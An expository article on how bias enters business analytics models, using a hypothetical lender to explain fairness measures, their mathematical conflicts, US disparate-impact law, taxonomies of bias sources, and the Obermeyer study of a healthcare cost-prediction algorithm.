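# How bias enters business analytics models: data, proxy variables, decision rules and feedback loops

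## From business records to decisions, and what counts as bias

Business analytics models are statistical or machine-learning models whose output informs a firm's decisions, such as whether to make a loan, what price to show a customer, where to offer a delivery service or which patients to examine first. Such a model finds patterns associated with an outcome in records of past cases and uses them to predict that outcome for new cases. These predictions can disadvantage some groups of people, often along lines of race, sex or income, and often without anyone at the firm intending it. De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics*, collected cases from online pricing, credit scoring, advertising, delivery, hiring and health care. The causes differed from case to case, and they note that a single system can have several.

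This is easiest to see in lending, because the outcome is simple (the borrower repays or does not) and discrimination in credit has been illegal in the United States since the 1970s.

### A lender's pipeline

Suppose a lender that makes personal loans has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, A and B, which might be two races, or men and women. The lender goes through a series of steps, called the decision pipeline, to get from its goal of making money to a letter refusing an applicant. A difference between the groups can enter at any of these steps.

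The chain starts with a goal. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) catalogued the choices that firms make before any modelling begins, many of them about what the firm is trying to do and for whom. Our lender wants profit. It has also decided only to grant or refuse loans, which rules out the longer or cheaper loan that some refused applicants could have managed. And it can only score people who apply. If its advertising never reaches group B, or branch staff talk B's customers out of applying, no later check on the model will detect that.

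The lender next chooses the target variable, the quantity the model will predict. Databases don't record creditworthiness directly, so the lender uses something it can count, such as three missed payments within two years. A borrower with irregular wages who pays late but in full may then be classed as a failure. If such borrowers are more common in B, the definition alone creates a gap in recorded failure rates.

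The lender then turns to its past loans, each of which has a label, the recorded value of the target variable. Labels and credit histories can be wrong, and more so for one group than another. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of immigrant communities that historically borrowed through informal channels. A credit history built from bank loans leaves out much of what their members paid back. Many applicants have no label because the lender turned them down and never learned whether they would have repaid.

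The inputs are what the lender knows about an applicant at the time, such as income, job, credit history and address. Leaving out group membership does not remove that information if it can largely be inferred from address or job. A slight change to the list of inputs can also reverse which of two applicants scores higher.

Fitting means choosing weights for those inputs so that the total error on past cases is small. A group that supplies most of the cases contributes most of that total, so the weights suit it best. The fitted model turns each new application into a score, here the estimated probability of repayment, and the lender sets a cut-off and accepts applications that score above it. The right cut-off depends on what a default costs compared with what a repaid loan earns. The usual calculation treats every wrong refusal as equally harmful, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that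 being refused a loan for education is not like being refused one of the same size for a holiday home.

A loan officer then makes the decision and may overrule the score, perhaps more readily for one group than another. The lender records whether accepted applicants repay or default, but it has no repayment record for those it refused. When it refits the model a year later, the data depend partly on its own earlier cut-off.

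### Three things people call bias

Mitchell and colleagues describe "bias" as an overloaded word, and much of the disagreement about models comes from people using the word to mean different things.

In statistics, bias is systematic error, meaning that an estimate misses the truth in a consistent direction. Suppose the lender's model gives a certain set of B applicants a 50% chance of repaying, but 60% of them would repay. The model is biased, and anyone with the outcomes can detect it. A model can be biased in this sense without favouring either group, for example if it underestimates every applicant's chance of repaying by five percentage points.

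A disparity is a measured difference between groups in decisions, prices or errors, whatever its cause. It can exist even when every decision is correct. Suppose the lender could predict perfectly who will repay, and accepted only the 800 of A's applicants and 600 of B's who would. The groups' acceptance rates would still differ by 20 percentage points.

An unjustified disparity is a difference without a good enough reason, and this is usually what "biased algorithm" means in a headline. De-Arteaga and colleagues define unfairness as systematic deviation from statistical, moral or regulatory standards. The moral and regulatory standards have to come from outside the data, as the example of the lender with perfect foresight shows. The lender's defender and a critic can agree on every number and still disagree about whether the 20-point difference is justified. The defender will say that it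 reflects only repayment. The critic may answer that B's members repay less often because employers pay them less for the same work, and that refusing them credit extends that injustice. Mitchell and colleagues call the critic's concern societal bias, meaning an accurate record of an objectionable state of affairs, and they doubt that it always has a technical remedy. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a study of scores that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, says more bluntly that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

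### Treatment and impact in US law

American law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. One is disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. A lender commits it by deducting points from women's scores, or by choosing a neutral-looking input in order to disadvantage them.

A neutral practice has a disparate impact when it burdens one protected group more than others without sufficient justification. The plaintiff need not prove intent, but the firm can defend the practice by showing a legitimate reason that meets the legal standard.

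Disparate impact is therefore close to "unjustified disparity", and a court decides what counts as a justification. Computer scientists use "disparate impact" more loosely. Chouldechova applies it to any penalty policy that causes unintended, disproportionate harm to one group, whether or not the policy can be justified.

Whether disparate impact is a ground for liability depends on the statute. The Supreme Court accepted it for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) and for housing in the *Inclusive Communities* case (2015). It has never ruled on whether disparate impact applies under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. For decades regulators held that it did, relying on congressional reports from the 1970s that pointed to *Griggs* as a guide. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes the rules, reversed this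 position in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule in force since July 21, 2026. It argues that the act lacks the effects-based language that the Court has found in other statutes. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6*, the official interpretation of the rule, a neutral criterion remains illegal only if it works as a proxy for a protected trait and the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or disfavour people by that trait.

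The change applies to credit cards, car loans and personal loans like those of the invented lender. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and some state laws also recognise such claims (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026). Two organisations represented by the National Consumer Law Center challenged the rule in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, according to the Center's press release *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

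### Measuring a difference

This field relies mostly on three measures. In the notation used here, G is an applicant's group, Y = 1 if the applicant would repay, S is the score, and D = 1 if the lender accepts. P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability of acceptance given that the applicant is in group A.

The selection rate is the share of a group that the lender accepts:

P(D = 1 | G = g)

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, means selecting people from each group at the same rate. It can be calculated from the decisions and each person's group, without outcome data. A common legal rule of thumb, the 80% rule, treats a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object that a lender could satisfy parity by choosing carefully in one group and accepting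 unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match. If the groups repay at different rates, parity would also prevent a lender with perfect foresight from accepting exactly the people who will repay.

Their alternative is to look only at people who would repay and ask that they have the same chance of a loan in either group. The equal opportunity gap is the shortfall from that standard:

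P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) − P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Perfect prediction always brings this gap to zero. Hardt and colleagues count this in the measure's favour because a lender that wants to close the gap has a reason to predict better. But calculating the gap requires knowing which refused applicants would have repaid, and the lender's own records do not show this.

Calibration starts from the score instead. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score repay at the same rate:

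P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every score s

The stricter version adds that this common rate equals s, so nine in ten applicants with a score of 0.9 repay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) make the case for calibration in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. If a score of 0.9 meant a 90% repayment rate in group A and 75% in group B, a loan officer who knew this would have an incentive to treat two applicants with the same score differently. Calibration alone is a weak safeguard, though. A lender could ignore individual credit histories, score all applicants by their neighbourhood's average repayment rate, and still have a calibrated score, while refusing every reliable borrower in the poorer neighbourhoods.

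Fu, Huang and Singh (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Bias*, distinguish equal opportunity, which requires the same decisions for people with the same qualifications, from calibration, which requires the same qualifications among people who received the same score.

### The lender's figures

Now suppose the lender has a decent score instead of perfect foresight. Of the 1,000 applicants in each group, 800 would repay in group A and 600 in group B. The score puts every applicant into one of two classes. In both groups, 90% of the upper class and 40% of the lower class would repay, so the score is calibrated. The lender accepts the upper class and refuses the lower.

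The size of each class follows from the totals. If n members of A are in the upper class, then 0.9n + 0.4(1,000 − n) must equal 800, so n = 800. The same calculation for B gives n = 400.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Upper class, accepted | 800 | 400 |
| Repay, among those accepted | 720 | 360 |
| Lower class, refused | 200 | 600 |
| Would have repaid, among those refused | 80 | 240 |
| Selection rate | 80% | 40% |
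| Share of all repayers whom the lender accepts | 90% | 60% |
| Share of all defaulters whom the lender accepts | 40% | 10% |
| Repayment rate among those accepted | 90% | 90% |

The lender applies one rule to everybody, and its score means the same thing in both groups. Yet people who would repay have a 90% chance of a loan in A (720 of 800) and a 60% chance in B (360 of 600), an equal opportunity gap of 30 percentage points. B's selection rate is half of A's, far below the four-fifths mark. People who would not repay are also more likely to get a loan in A (80 of 200, or 40%) than in B (40 of 400, or 10%).

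This lender's statistician finds no error in the score, while a civil-rights group finds 240 reliable people in B without credit, three times as many as in A. Both calculations are correct, so whether the lender is biased depends on what counts as bias.

### Why the measures collide

A real dispute of this kind prompted the theoretical work. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. The company behind COMPAS answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races. Chouldechova analysed 6,150 of the same Florida records and found that both sides were right. The reoffending rate in the data was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and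 when base rates differ that much, a score whose high-risk ratings are equally reliable for both groups will have unequal error rates.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved the general result. They consider three conditions on a score:

- calibration within each group, in the strict sense;
- the same average score in both groups for people who turn out positive (here, those who would repay);
- the same average score in both groups for people who turn out negative (those who would default).

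All three can hold at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate, meaning the same share of positives.

The lender's own figures illustrate the proof. Calibration requires the scores in each group to add up to the number of repayers, which is 800 in A and 600 in B. Let x be the average score of defaulters and y the average score of repayers. The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so 200x + 800y = 800 for A and 400x + 600y = 600 for B. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every defaulter must score zero and every repayer must score one. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and many pairs of x and y would satisfy them. The lender's actual averages differ between the groups, at 0.85 for A's repayers and 0.70 for B's, and 0.60 for A's defaulters and 0.45 for B's.

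Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. This holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to a loan officer who assigns probabilities as well as to a machine.

Chouldechova reached the parallel result for yes-or-no decisions. Let p be the share of a group that would repay and let precision be the repayment rate among those accepted. Then

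share of defaulters accepted = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × share of repayers accepted

This gives 4 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.4 for A and 1.5 × 1/9 × 0.6 = 0.1 for B, as in the table. If both groups have the same precision, below 100%, but different values of p, then the share of repayers accepted and the share of defaulters accepted cannot both be equal across the groups.

The result allows a lender to have equal precision and a zero equal opportunity gap, but not to lend to defaulters in both groups at the same rate as well. If better data let the lender find 90% of B's repayers at the same 90% precision, the gap would vanish, and 15% of B's defaulters would get loans against 40% of A's. Without better data, the lender could close the gap by refusing a random third of A's upper class, which would turn away 240 more people who would have repaid and help nobody in B. Or it could accept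 three quarters of B's lower class, 450 people, of whom 270 would default. Either change would also treat applicants with identical scores differently because of their group, which is disparate treatment. Hardt and colleagues found the same conflict in FICO scores, the standard American credit scores.

So no single test for bias can pass every fair system and fail every unfair one. When base rates differ between groups and predictions are imperfect, as at nearly every lender, some reasonable measure of fairness will come out unequal, and someone has to choose which inequality matters most for the decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues likewise conclude that no off-the-shelf audit can certify a firm's system as fair.

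The measures also don't show what caused the numbers. Each uses only the group, the outcome, and the score or decision, and Hardt and colleagues proved that no test limited to those quantities can always distinguish between situations that produced the numbers in different ways. For example, two lenders could both have the table above. At one, B's members repay less often because their wages are lower. At the other, B's members repay as often as A's, but the collections department records B's late payments as defaults.

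## How the literature classifies the sources of bias

The two lenders with identical tables need different repairs because one has lower-paid applicants in B and the other has faulty records. Researchers have been classifying causes like these since the 1990s. Their lists overlap a good deal and differ mostly in how they are organized. Some group biases by origin, others by the stage of the decision pipeline at which they enter.

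### Sorting by origin

Friedman and Nissenbaum distinguished three kinds of bias in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), when few firms used machine learning. Preexisting bias comes from society, including its institutions and the attitudes of the people who commission and design a system. Technical bias comes from the technology, for example from the limits of a method or from an attempt to turn a human judgement into a formula. Emergent bias appears only after people start using the system, when its users or the world around it change. At the lender, B's lower wages would be a preexisting bias, and a fitting method that works badly for small groups would be a technical one. A score designed for salaried staff would develop an emergent bias if most of the lender's customers became freelancers.

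*A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) argues that machine learning needs all three categories, because biases already in the data are only part of the risk. Some systems keep learning from people's responses, such as clicks and likes, which can amplify a small initial bias.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later published another three-part scheme. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes systemic, statistical and human bias. Broadly, systemic bias comes from how institutions work, statistical bias from samples and calculations, and human bias from the judgement of the people who build a model or act on its output. NIST considers the statistical definition of bias too narrow to cover the risks of AI. Its categories don't correspond to steps in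 the pipeline. For example, a loan officer's prejudice is a human bias whether it shaped the old loan files or leads the officer to overrule a score today.

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, identify five sources of bias: the training data, the algorithm's focus (the information it uses or ignores), its processing, its transfer to a new context, and the user's interpretation of its output. They also ask whether a bias interferes with the proper functioning of the system. Some biases are harmless. A lender with only thirty past borrowers in some occupation does well to pull its estimate for them towards the average for all borrowers. The new estimate is biased in the statistical sense but will usually be closer to the truth. When a bias causes trouble, the developer can sometimes adjust the algorithm. In other cases the user has to compensate, as when a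 loan officer allows for a score that is too low for recent immigrants.

### Routes to discrimination

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) went through the steps of building a model and looked for ways each one could disadvantage a protected group. They wanted to know how American discrimination law would handle a model that nobody had designed to discriminate. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, counts five unintentional routes to discrimination in Barocas and Selbst's essay and a sixth that is deliberate.

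The first route is the choice of target variable and class labels, the categories its values fall into. An employer that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late will mark down people who cannot afford to live near work, however well they do the job. The second is the labelled examples the model learns from. In the 1980s a British medical school fitted an admissions program to its own past decisions, and the program disadvantaged women and people with an immigrant background, as the human selectors had. The third is data collection, which can produce too few records for a group, or too many if officials have watched it more closely.

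Feature selection, the choice of inputs, is the fourth route. Barocas and Selbst illustrated it to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015). Employers give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's university because the information costs them nothing. They therefore misjudge able people who studied elsewhere, and members of some protected groups graduate from the favoured universities less often. The fifth route is proxies. The company Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors of whether an employee would quit. It left distance out, knowing that residential segregation could link it to race.

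Masking is deliberate discrimination in which a firm hides its intent by using an innocent-seeming input as a stand-in for a protected trait. Barocas and Selbst thought it less pressing than accidental discrimination, since employers who discriminate are already hard to catch and have little need for such a complicated disguise. In American consumer credit, however, masking is now the only use of a neutral-looking criterion that the CFPB's 2026 rule forbids.

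### Sorting by stage

Suresh and Guttag, computer scientists at MIT, sort by the point in a model's life cycle at which the problem arises. Their first version, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), had five categories. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, have seven:

- **Historical bias:** the data are accurate, but a model that reflects the world they describe does harm.
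- **Representation bias:** the data contain too little about some of the people the model will meet, and it works worse for them.
- **Measurement bias:** an input or label is a poor stand-in for the thing it represents, or a worse one for some groups than for others.
- **Aggregation bias:** a single model covers groups for which the same input means different things.
- **Learning bias:** a choice made in fitting, such as the objective, widens differences in performance.
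- **Evaluation bias:** the test data or the measures of success don't reflect the people on whom the firm will use the model.
- **Deployment bias:** people use the model differently from the way its designers intended.

Learning bias can come from a choice unrelated to fairness, such as shrinking a model so that it needs less computing power. In experiments that Suresh and Guttag cite, the smaller models kept information about the most common kinds of case and did worse on the rare ones. Deployment bias can arise even when a model works well, for example when a court uses a score for the risk of reoffending to help set the length of a sentence.

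De-Arteaga and colleagues, writing for a business analytics audience, group the sources of bias into three stages: data, estimation and deployment. At the data stage, a sample may leave people out, or an input may predict well for one group and badly for another. For example, a questionnaire may ask about a "red rash", which is informative only on some skin colours. The recorded outcome may also be a poor proxy or a prejudiced human assessment. At the estimation stage, the majority group has more influence on the fitted weights, even if every group appears in its true proportion. At the deployment stage, bias can enter through managers' choices, since they can often accept or override a recommendation. If store managers follow a forecast more readily in some neighbourhoods than in others, stock can be uneven even when the forecast is unbiased.

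*A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2021) arranges its categories of bias around a loop in which data shape the algorithm, the algorithm's output affects users, and users' behaviour produces new data. This makes it easier to see how a bias can return to the data than a list of stages from data to deployment would.

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in a chapter of *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, extend the stage approach to newer systems. They say there are nine sources of bias, though their table lists ten. Two are new. Retrieval bias arises when a system answers a question by searching documents, and the search favours groups and languages with a lot of written material. Memory bias arises when an AI agent stores an inference about a person, such as "likely low income", and treats it as a fact in every later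 dealing with them. Neither can occur in a model that only turns a row of figures into a score, but both could affect a lender that lets an AI agent talk to applicants. Both are partly old problems, since a thin document collection resembles an unrepresentative sample and a stored guess resembles a bad measurement. But they can arise even when the original model's training data is faultless, so an audit of that data would miss them.

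The chapter also adds labelling and feedback as categories but drops evaluation bias. Two of its own figures help show why that is a loss. It reports that Buolamwini and Gebru found commercial face classifiers wrong on up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, against 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Suresh and Guttag note that dark-skinned women make up only 4.4% of the images in one common benchmark. At that share, an error rate of 34.7% adds 1.5 percentage points to the overall error, so a developer looking only at the total could easily miss the disparity.

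### The names side by side

The table matches the schemes to the stages of the decision pipeline. "What the data record" covers the target variable, labels and inputs. The matches are approximate because several categories span more than one stage.

| Scheme | Society, before the data | Who is in the data | What the data record | Fitting and testing | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | Preexisting | Preexisting or technical | Preexisting or technical | Technical | Emergent |
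| Barocas and Selbst (masking can occur at any stage) | Proxies | Data collection | Target variable and class labels; labelled examples; feature selection | No entry | No entry |
| Danks and London | Training data | Training data | Training data; focus | Processing | Transfer context; interpretation |
| Suresh and Guttag | Historical | Representation | Measurement | Aggregation; learning; evaluation | Deployment |
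| Mehrabi and colleagues | User to data | User to data; data to algorithm | Data to algorithm | Data to algorithm; algorithm to user | Algorithm to user |
| Schwartz and colleagues (NIST) | Systemic | Statistical | Statistical or human | Statistical | Human |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | No entry | Sampling | Differential subgroup validity; biased observed outcomes | Optimisation objectives and evaluation | Adoption |
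| Darapaneni and colleagues | Historical | Representation | Measurement; labelling | Aggregation; learning | Deployment; feedback; retrieval; memory |

The gap in De-Arteaga and colleagues' row is awkward for a scheme meant for business. One of their own leading examples is Staples, which based its online prices partly on how close a customer was to competitors' stores. As a result, it charged more to low-income customers, who often lived farther from those stores. The distances were correct and the data included all the customers. The nearest heading in their scheme is an overly narrow objective. Barocas and Selbst would call distance a proxy, and Suresh and Guttag could call the case historical bias.

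### One case in several categories

Papers often classify the same case under different sources of bias. One example is a police force that uses past crime records to decide where to patrol. Zuiderveen Borgesius classifies this as biased data collection, because if officers stop more people from one group, that group will be overrepresented in the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues classify it as mismeasurement, because the records show arrests and victims' reports rather than crimes themselves. Darapaneni and colleagues classify it as feedback, because patrols lead to arrests, which lead to more patrols.

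The labels describe successive steps of one process, and each step suggests its own remedy. The police force could check some areas at random, replace arrests with an outcome that depends less on where officers go, or exclude from the next round of data any arrests that its own predictions produced. An insurer that investigates some customers' claims for fraud more often than others' has the same three options. Suresh and Guttag say that their categories are not mutually exclusive, so a label from any of these lists is a hypothesis about where to intervene.

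### What a stage can hide

A firm that sorts bias by stage knows which team should look at a problem, but it can split one cause into several findings. Suppose banks avoided B's neighbourhoods for decades. The lender then has few past loans to B's members, which is representation bias. Their credit files omit what they repaid elsewhere, which is measurement bias. Some have less saved because they had to borrow on worse terms, so they do default more often, which is historical bias. Auditors working by stage would send these findings to different people as unrelated faults. Friedman and Nissenbaum's scheme classifies all three as preexisting bias, with a single origin in the banks' conduct.

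Suresh and Guttag also leave out intent. They classify each harm by where it enters, not why, so they have no category for a lender that masks discrimination through its target variable, inputs or cut-off.

Classifying biases by origin also groups together problems that need different responses. Prejudiced ratings by past managers and accurate records of low wages are both preexisting biases, but an analyst can correct the ratings and cannot change the wage records without making them false. Barocas and Selbst separate the two. In their account, some models discriminate because they are "not good enough", having learned from bad examples, skewed samples or crude inputs. Others discriminate because they are "too good" and accurately pick up an unequal distribution of the traits an employer wants. Barocas and Selbst expected the law on disparate impact in employment to work better against the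 first group, because a plaintiff can attack a faulty model as a poor predictor, while an accurate model of a trait that matters to the job has a good chance of surviving.

### Accurate data about an unequal world

Suresh and Guttag show why the distinction matters with two hypothetical cases. A medical researcher's model misses too many heart attacks in women, so she adds more records of women who had them, and the model improves. A colleague's hiring model rates women poorly, so he also adds more women's records, but this doesn't help because his labels are human ratings of applicants, and the new ratings reflect the same prejudice as the old ones.

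They then write the pipeline as a chain of functions. X and Y are people's real characteristics and outcomes. A sampling function, s, picks some of the people. Two measurement functions, r and t, turn X and Y into the inputs and labels that the firm records, and fitting produces the model, f. A function k measures the model's performance, and h turns a prediction into a decision. Representation bias usually lies in s, measurement bias in r or t, aggregation and learning bias in f, evaluation bias in k or the test data, and deployment bias in h. Historical bias lies in X and Y, before any function is applied. Collecting more data in the same way changes only s, so it cannot correct measurement bias or historical bias.

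In the earlier example, the lender's collections department records late payments as defaults. Of 1,000 borrowers in B, 800 repay, but the books show 600. If the lender gathers 10,000 such records, about 8,000 borrowers will have repaid and the books will show about 6,000. The margin of error on B's repayment rate shrinks from about three percentage points to one, but the estimate is still 20 points too low. Checking the payments against bank statements would correct the records.

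At the other lender the same check finds nothing wrong, because 400 of every 1,000 borrowers in B really did default. Darapaneni and colleagues argue more generally that no data-quality programme can correct historical bias. They propose reweighting the data, constraining the model's outputs, or having trained people review its decisions. Suresh and Guttag suggest over- or under-sampling so that the model does not learn the inequality. The lender could copy the records of B's 600 repayers until it had 1,600 of them alongside the 400 defaulters, which would give B an 80% repayment rate like A's. If the new model's inputs revealed who belonged to B, it would predict about 200 defaults for every 1,000 loans to B's applicants, but 400 would occur.

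That would cost the lender money and leave 200 more people than expected with a default on their files. Reweighting makes more sense when the past outcome was somebody's choice, such as whom to interview, than when it depends on whether the borrower has the money. For this lender, changes outside the model are more promising, such as a longer loan with smaller payments or a policy decision to accept more losses in B. Either requires someone to decide how much of the inequality the lender should offset.

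Whether data are accurate can depend on what they are supposed to measure. Amazon built a tool to rate job applicants from ten years of its own hiring, and the tool learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". Darapaneni and colleagues classify this as historical bias and call the data accurate, while De-Arteaga and colleagues classify it under human assessments that can carry past prejudice. The data accurately recorded whom Amazon hired, but as a measure of who would have been good at the job, they were wrong about every capable woman the company had turned away. Which category fits depends on which of these Amazon wanted to predict.

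## Choosing what to predict: proxy targets

Like Amazon, most firms have no direct record of what they want to predict, such as which employees are good, which customers are loyal or which patients need help. They have sales figures, invoices and insurance claims collected for other purposes. So they pick a proxy target, a measurable outcome that the model predicts in place of the one the firm cares about. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of firms that look for the best job candidate by predicting each applicant's future sales or performance reviews.

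Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care about how they choose targets. The data scientists started from the data they had and tried one candidate target after another, whereas a psychologist designing a test would define the quantity first and then collect data to fit. The data scientists used five criteria: whether the target captured the goal (validity), was simple, could be predicted well, would carry over to other settings and could be built with the resources they had. When a candidate failed on one criterion, they often swapped it for another. Passi and Barocas, who spent eighteen months with a corporate data science team, also saw it change its target because the data for the first one weren't available. Swapping targets is a sensible way to finish a project, but the final target may be the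 easiest to predict rather than the closest to the goal.

### A measurement and its error

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply the distinction social scientists have long made between a construct and its measure. A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as creditworthiness, teaching ability or need for care, so researchers infer it from things they can observe, and each inference rests on assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms blamed on biased models come from a mismatch between the construct and the measure. For example, *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) describes a firm that measures the quality of its employees by their past salaries, and so builds existing gender and racial pay gaps into its idea of a good employee.

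The mismatch has a simple form:

measured outcome = true outcome + error, or M = T + e

Fairness depends on the average error in each group, b_A and b_B. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with the heights people state on dating websites. Men and women both exaggerate, but men exaggerate more. If everybody added three centimetres, the profiles would still rank people correctly. If men add three centimetres and women add one, a man and a woman who both claim 175 cm are 172 cm and 174 cm tall.

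The same happens to a model that learns from M. Suppose its scores are calibrated for M in both groups, and the average error in each group is the same at every score. People with score s then have an average measured outcome of s, so their average true outcome is s − b_A in group A and s − b_B in group B. At equal scores, the true outcomes of the two groups differ by

(s − b_B) − (s − b_A) = b_A − b_B

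An error that both groups share cancels out in a comparison of their scores, but any difference between their errors carries over to the scores in full. More records or a better algorithm won't reduce this difference, as with any measurement bias. It can affect the scores even if the model has no data on group membership, as long as the inputs reflect whatever causes the error.

The lender whose collections department recorded late payments as defaults had this kind of error because its records were false, but a proxy target can cause the same kind of error even when every record is true.

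### Cost in place of need

The best-documented case comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so their operators use commercial software to find the patients who should benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained one widely used tool's inputs and scores, along with patients' later outcomes, at a large academic hospital.

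The sample consisted of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all insured, from 2013 to 2015. The tool predicted each patient's total medical costs for the coming year from their age, sex and previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, prescriptions and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for the programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

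At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, 26% more than the 3.8 among white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Judging by earlier studies, the gap in diabetes severity alone implies a 30% difference in death rates.

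Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a correction by replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, information that no model has in advance, it is better evidence of the size of the problem than of what a corrected model would achieve.

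### Why the model looked accurate

The tool predicted costs well. At the median score, Black patients had subsequent costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The scores were therefore calibrated for cost across the two groups, apart from slightly underestimating Black patients' costs.

The calibration does not hold for illness, because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, which is the difference between the groups' average errors in the equation above. A Black patient has to be sicker than a white patient to have the same costs, so an accurate cost forecast understates the Black patient's need.

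Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending. Poor patients may struggle to reach a clinic or take time off work, even if they are insured. Relations with doctors also matter. In a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, those given a Black doctor were more likely to take up preventive care.

Black patients in the sample had 58% more active illnesses than white patients (1.90 against 1.20) but cost only 12% more per year ($8,442 against $7,540). A manager looking only at average bills would have had no reason to suspect underspending on Black patients.

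### Testing a measure without the true outcome

Nobody can observe T, so a firm cannot check a target the way it checks a prediction. Jacobs and Wallach recommend two kinds of indirect evidence from the social sciences. One is reliability, meaning that repeated measurements of an unchanged thing agree. They cite a model that rated teachers on changes in pupils' test scores. One New York teacher with 26 years' experience received 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability rarely changes that fast, so most of the swing was probably error.

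The other is validity, which has several aspects. A measure should capture the whole construct and nothing else, but medical costs reflect access to care as well as health. It should not track things it has no reason to track, yet only 18% of the patients the tool selected were Black, although Black patients were sicker. It should also predict related facts that were not used to build it, so patients with equal scores should have been about equally healthy, but they were not.

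*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that a conventional validity check would have accepted cost as a target because cost reliably measures how much care people use. That depends on what the check compares cost with. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the problem by comparing cost with health separately for each race. But industry practice supports the paper's argument. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used tools, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

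*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) recommends a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, which needs no data. The developer imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what would still be wrong. For example, a perfect forecast of healthcare costs would still rank a sick patient who cannot get to a doctor below a healthier one who can.

### Is the true goal too vague to measure?

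A developer may still object that the true goal has no usable measure. Health has many dimensions and no agreed unit, whereas insurers record costs to the cent, and the programme exists partly to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues agree that cost was a reasonable choice. To test the objection, they trained three new models in the same way, without using race, and changed only the target. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table shows what the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each score accounted for.

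| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the patients selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three targets are defensible, and the models perform similarly on most measures, but the Black share of selected patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last. Since the choice among reasonable targets makes such a difference, the vagueness of "need" is a reason to compare them.

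Even a hospital that cared only about savings would do better to predict avoidable costs than total cost. Care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, and it increases some other costs, such as primary care. Predicting avoidable costs also selects more Black patients.

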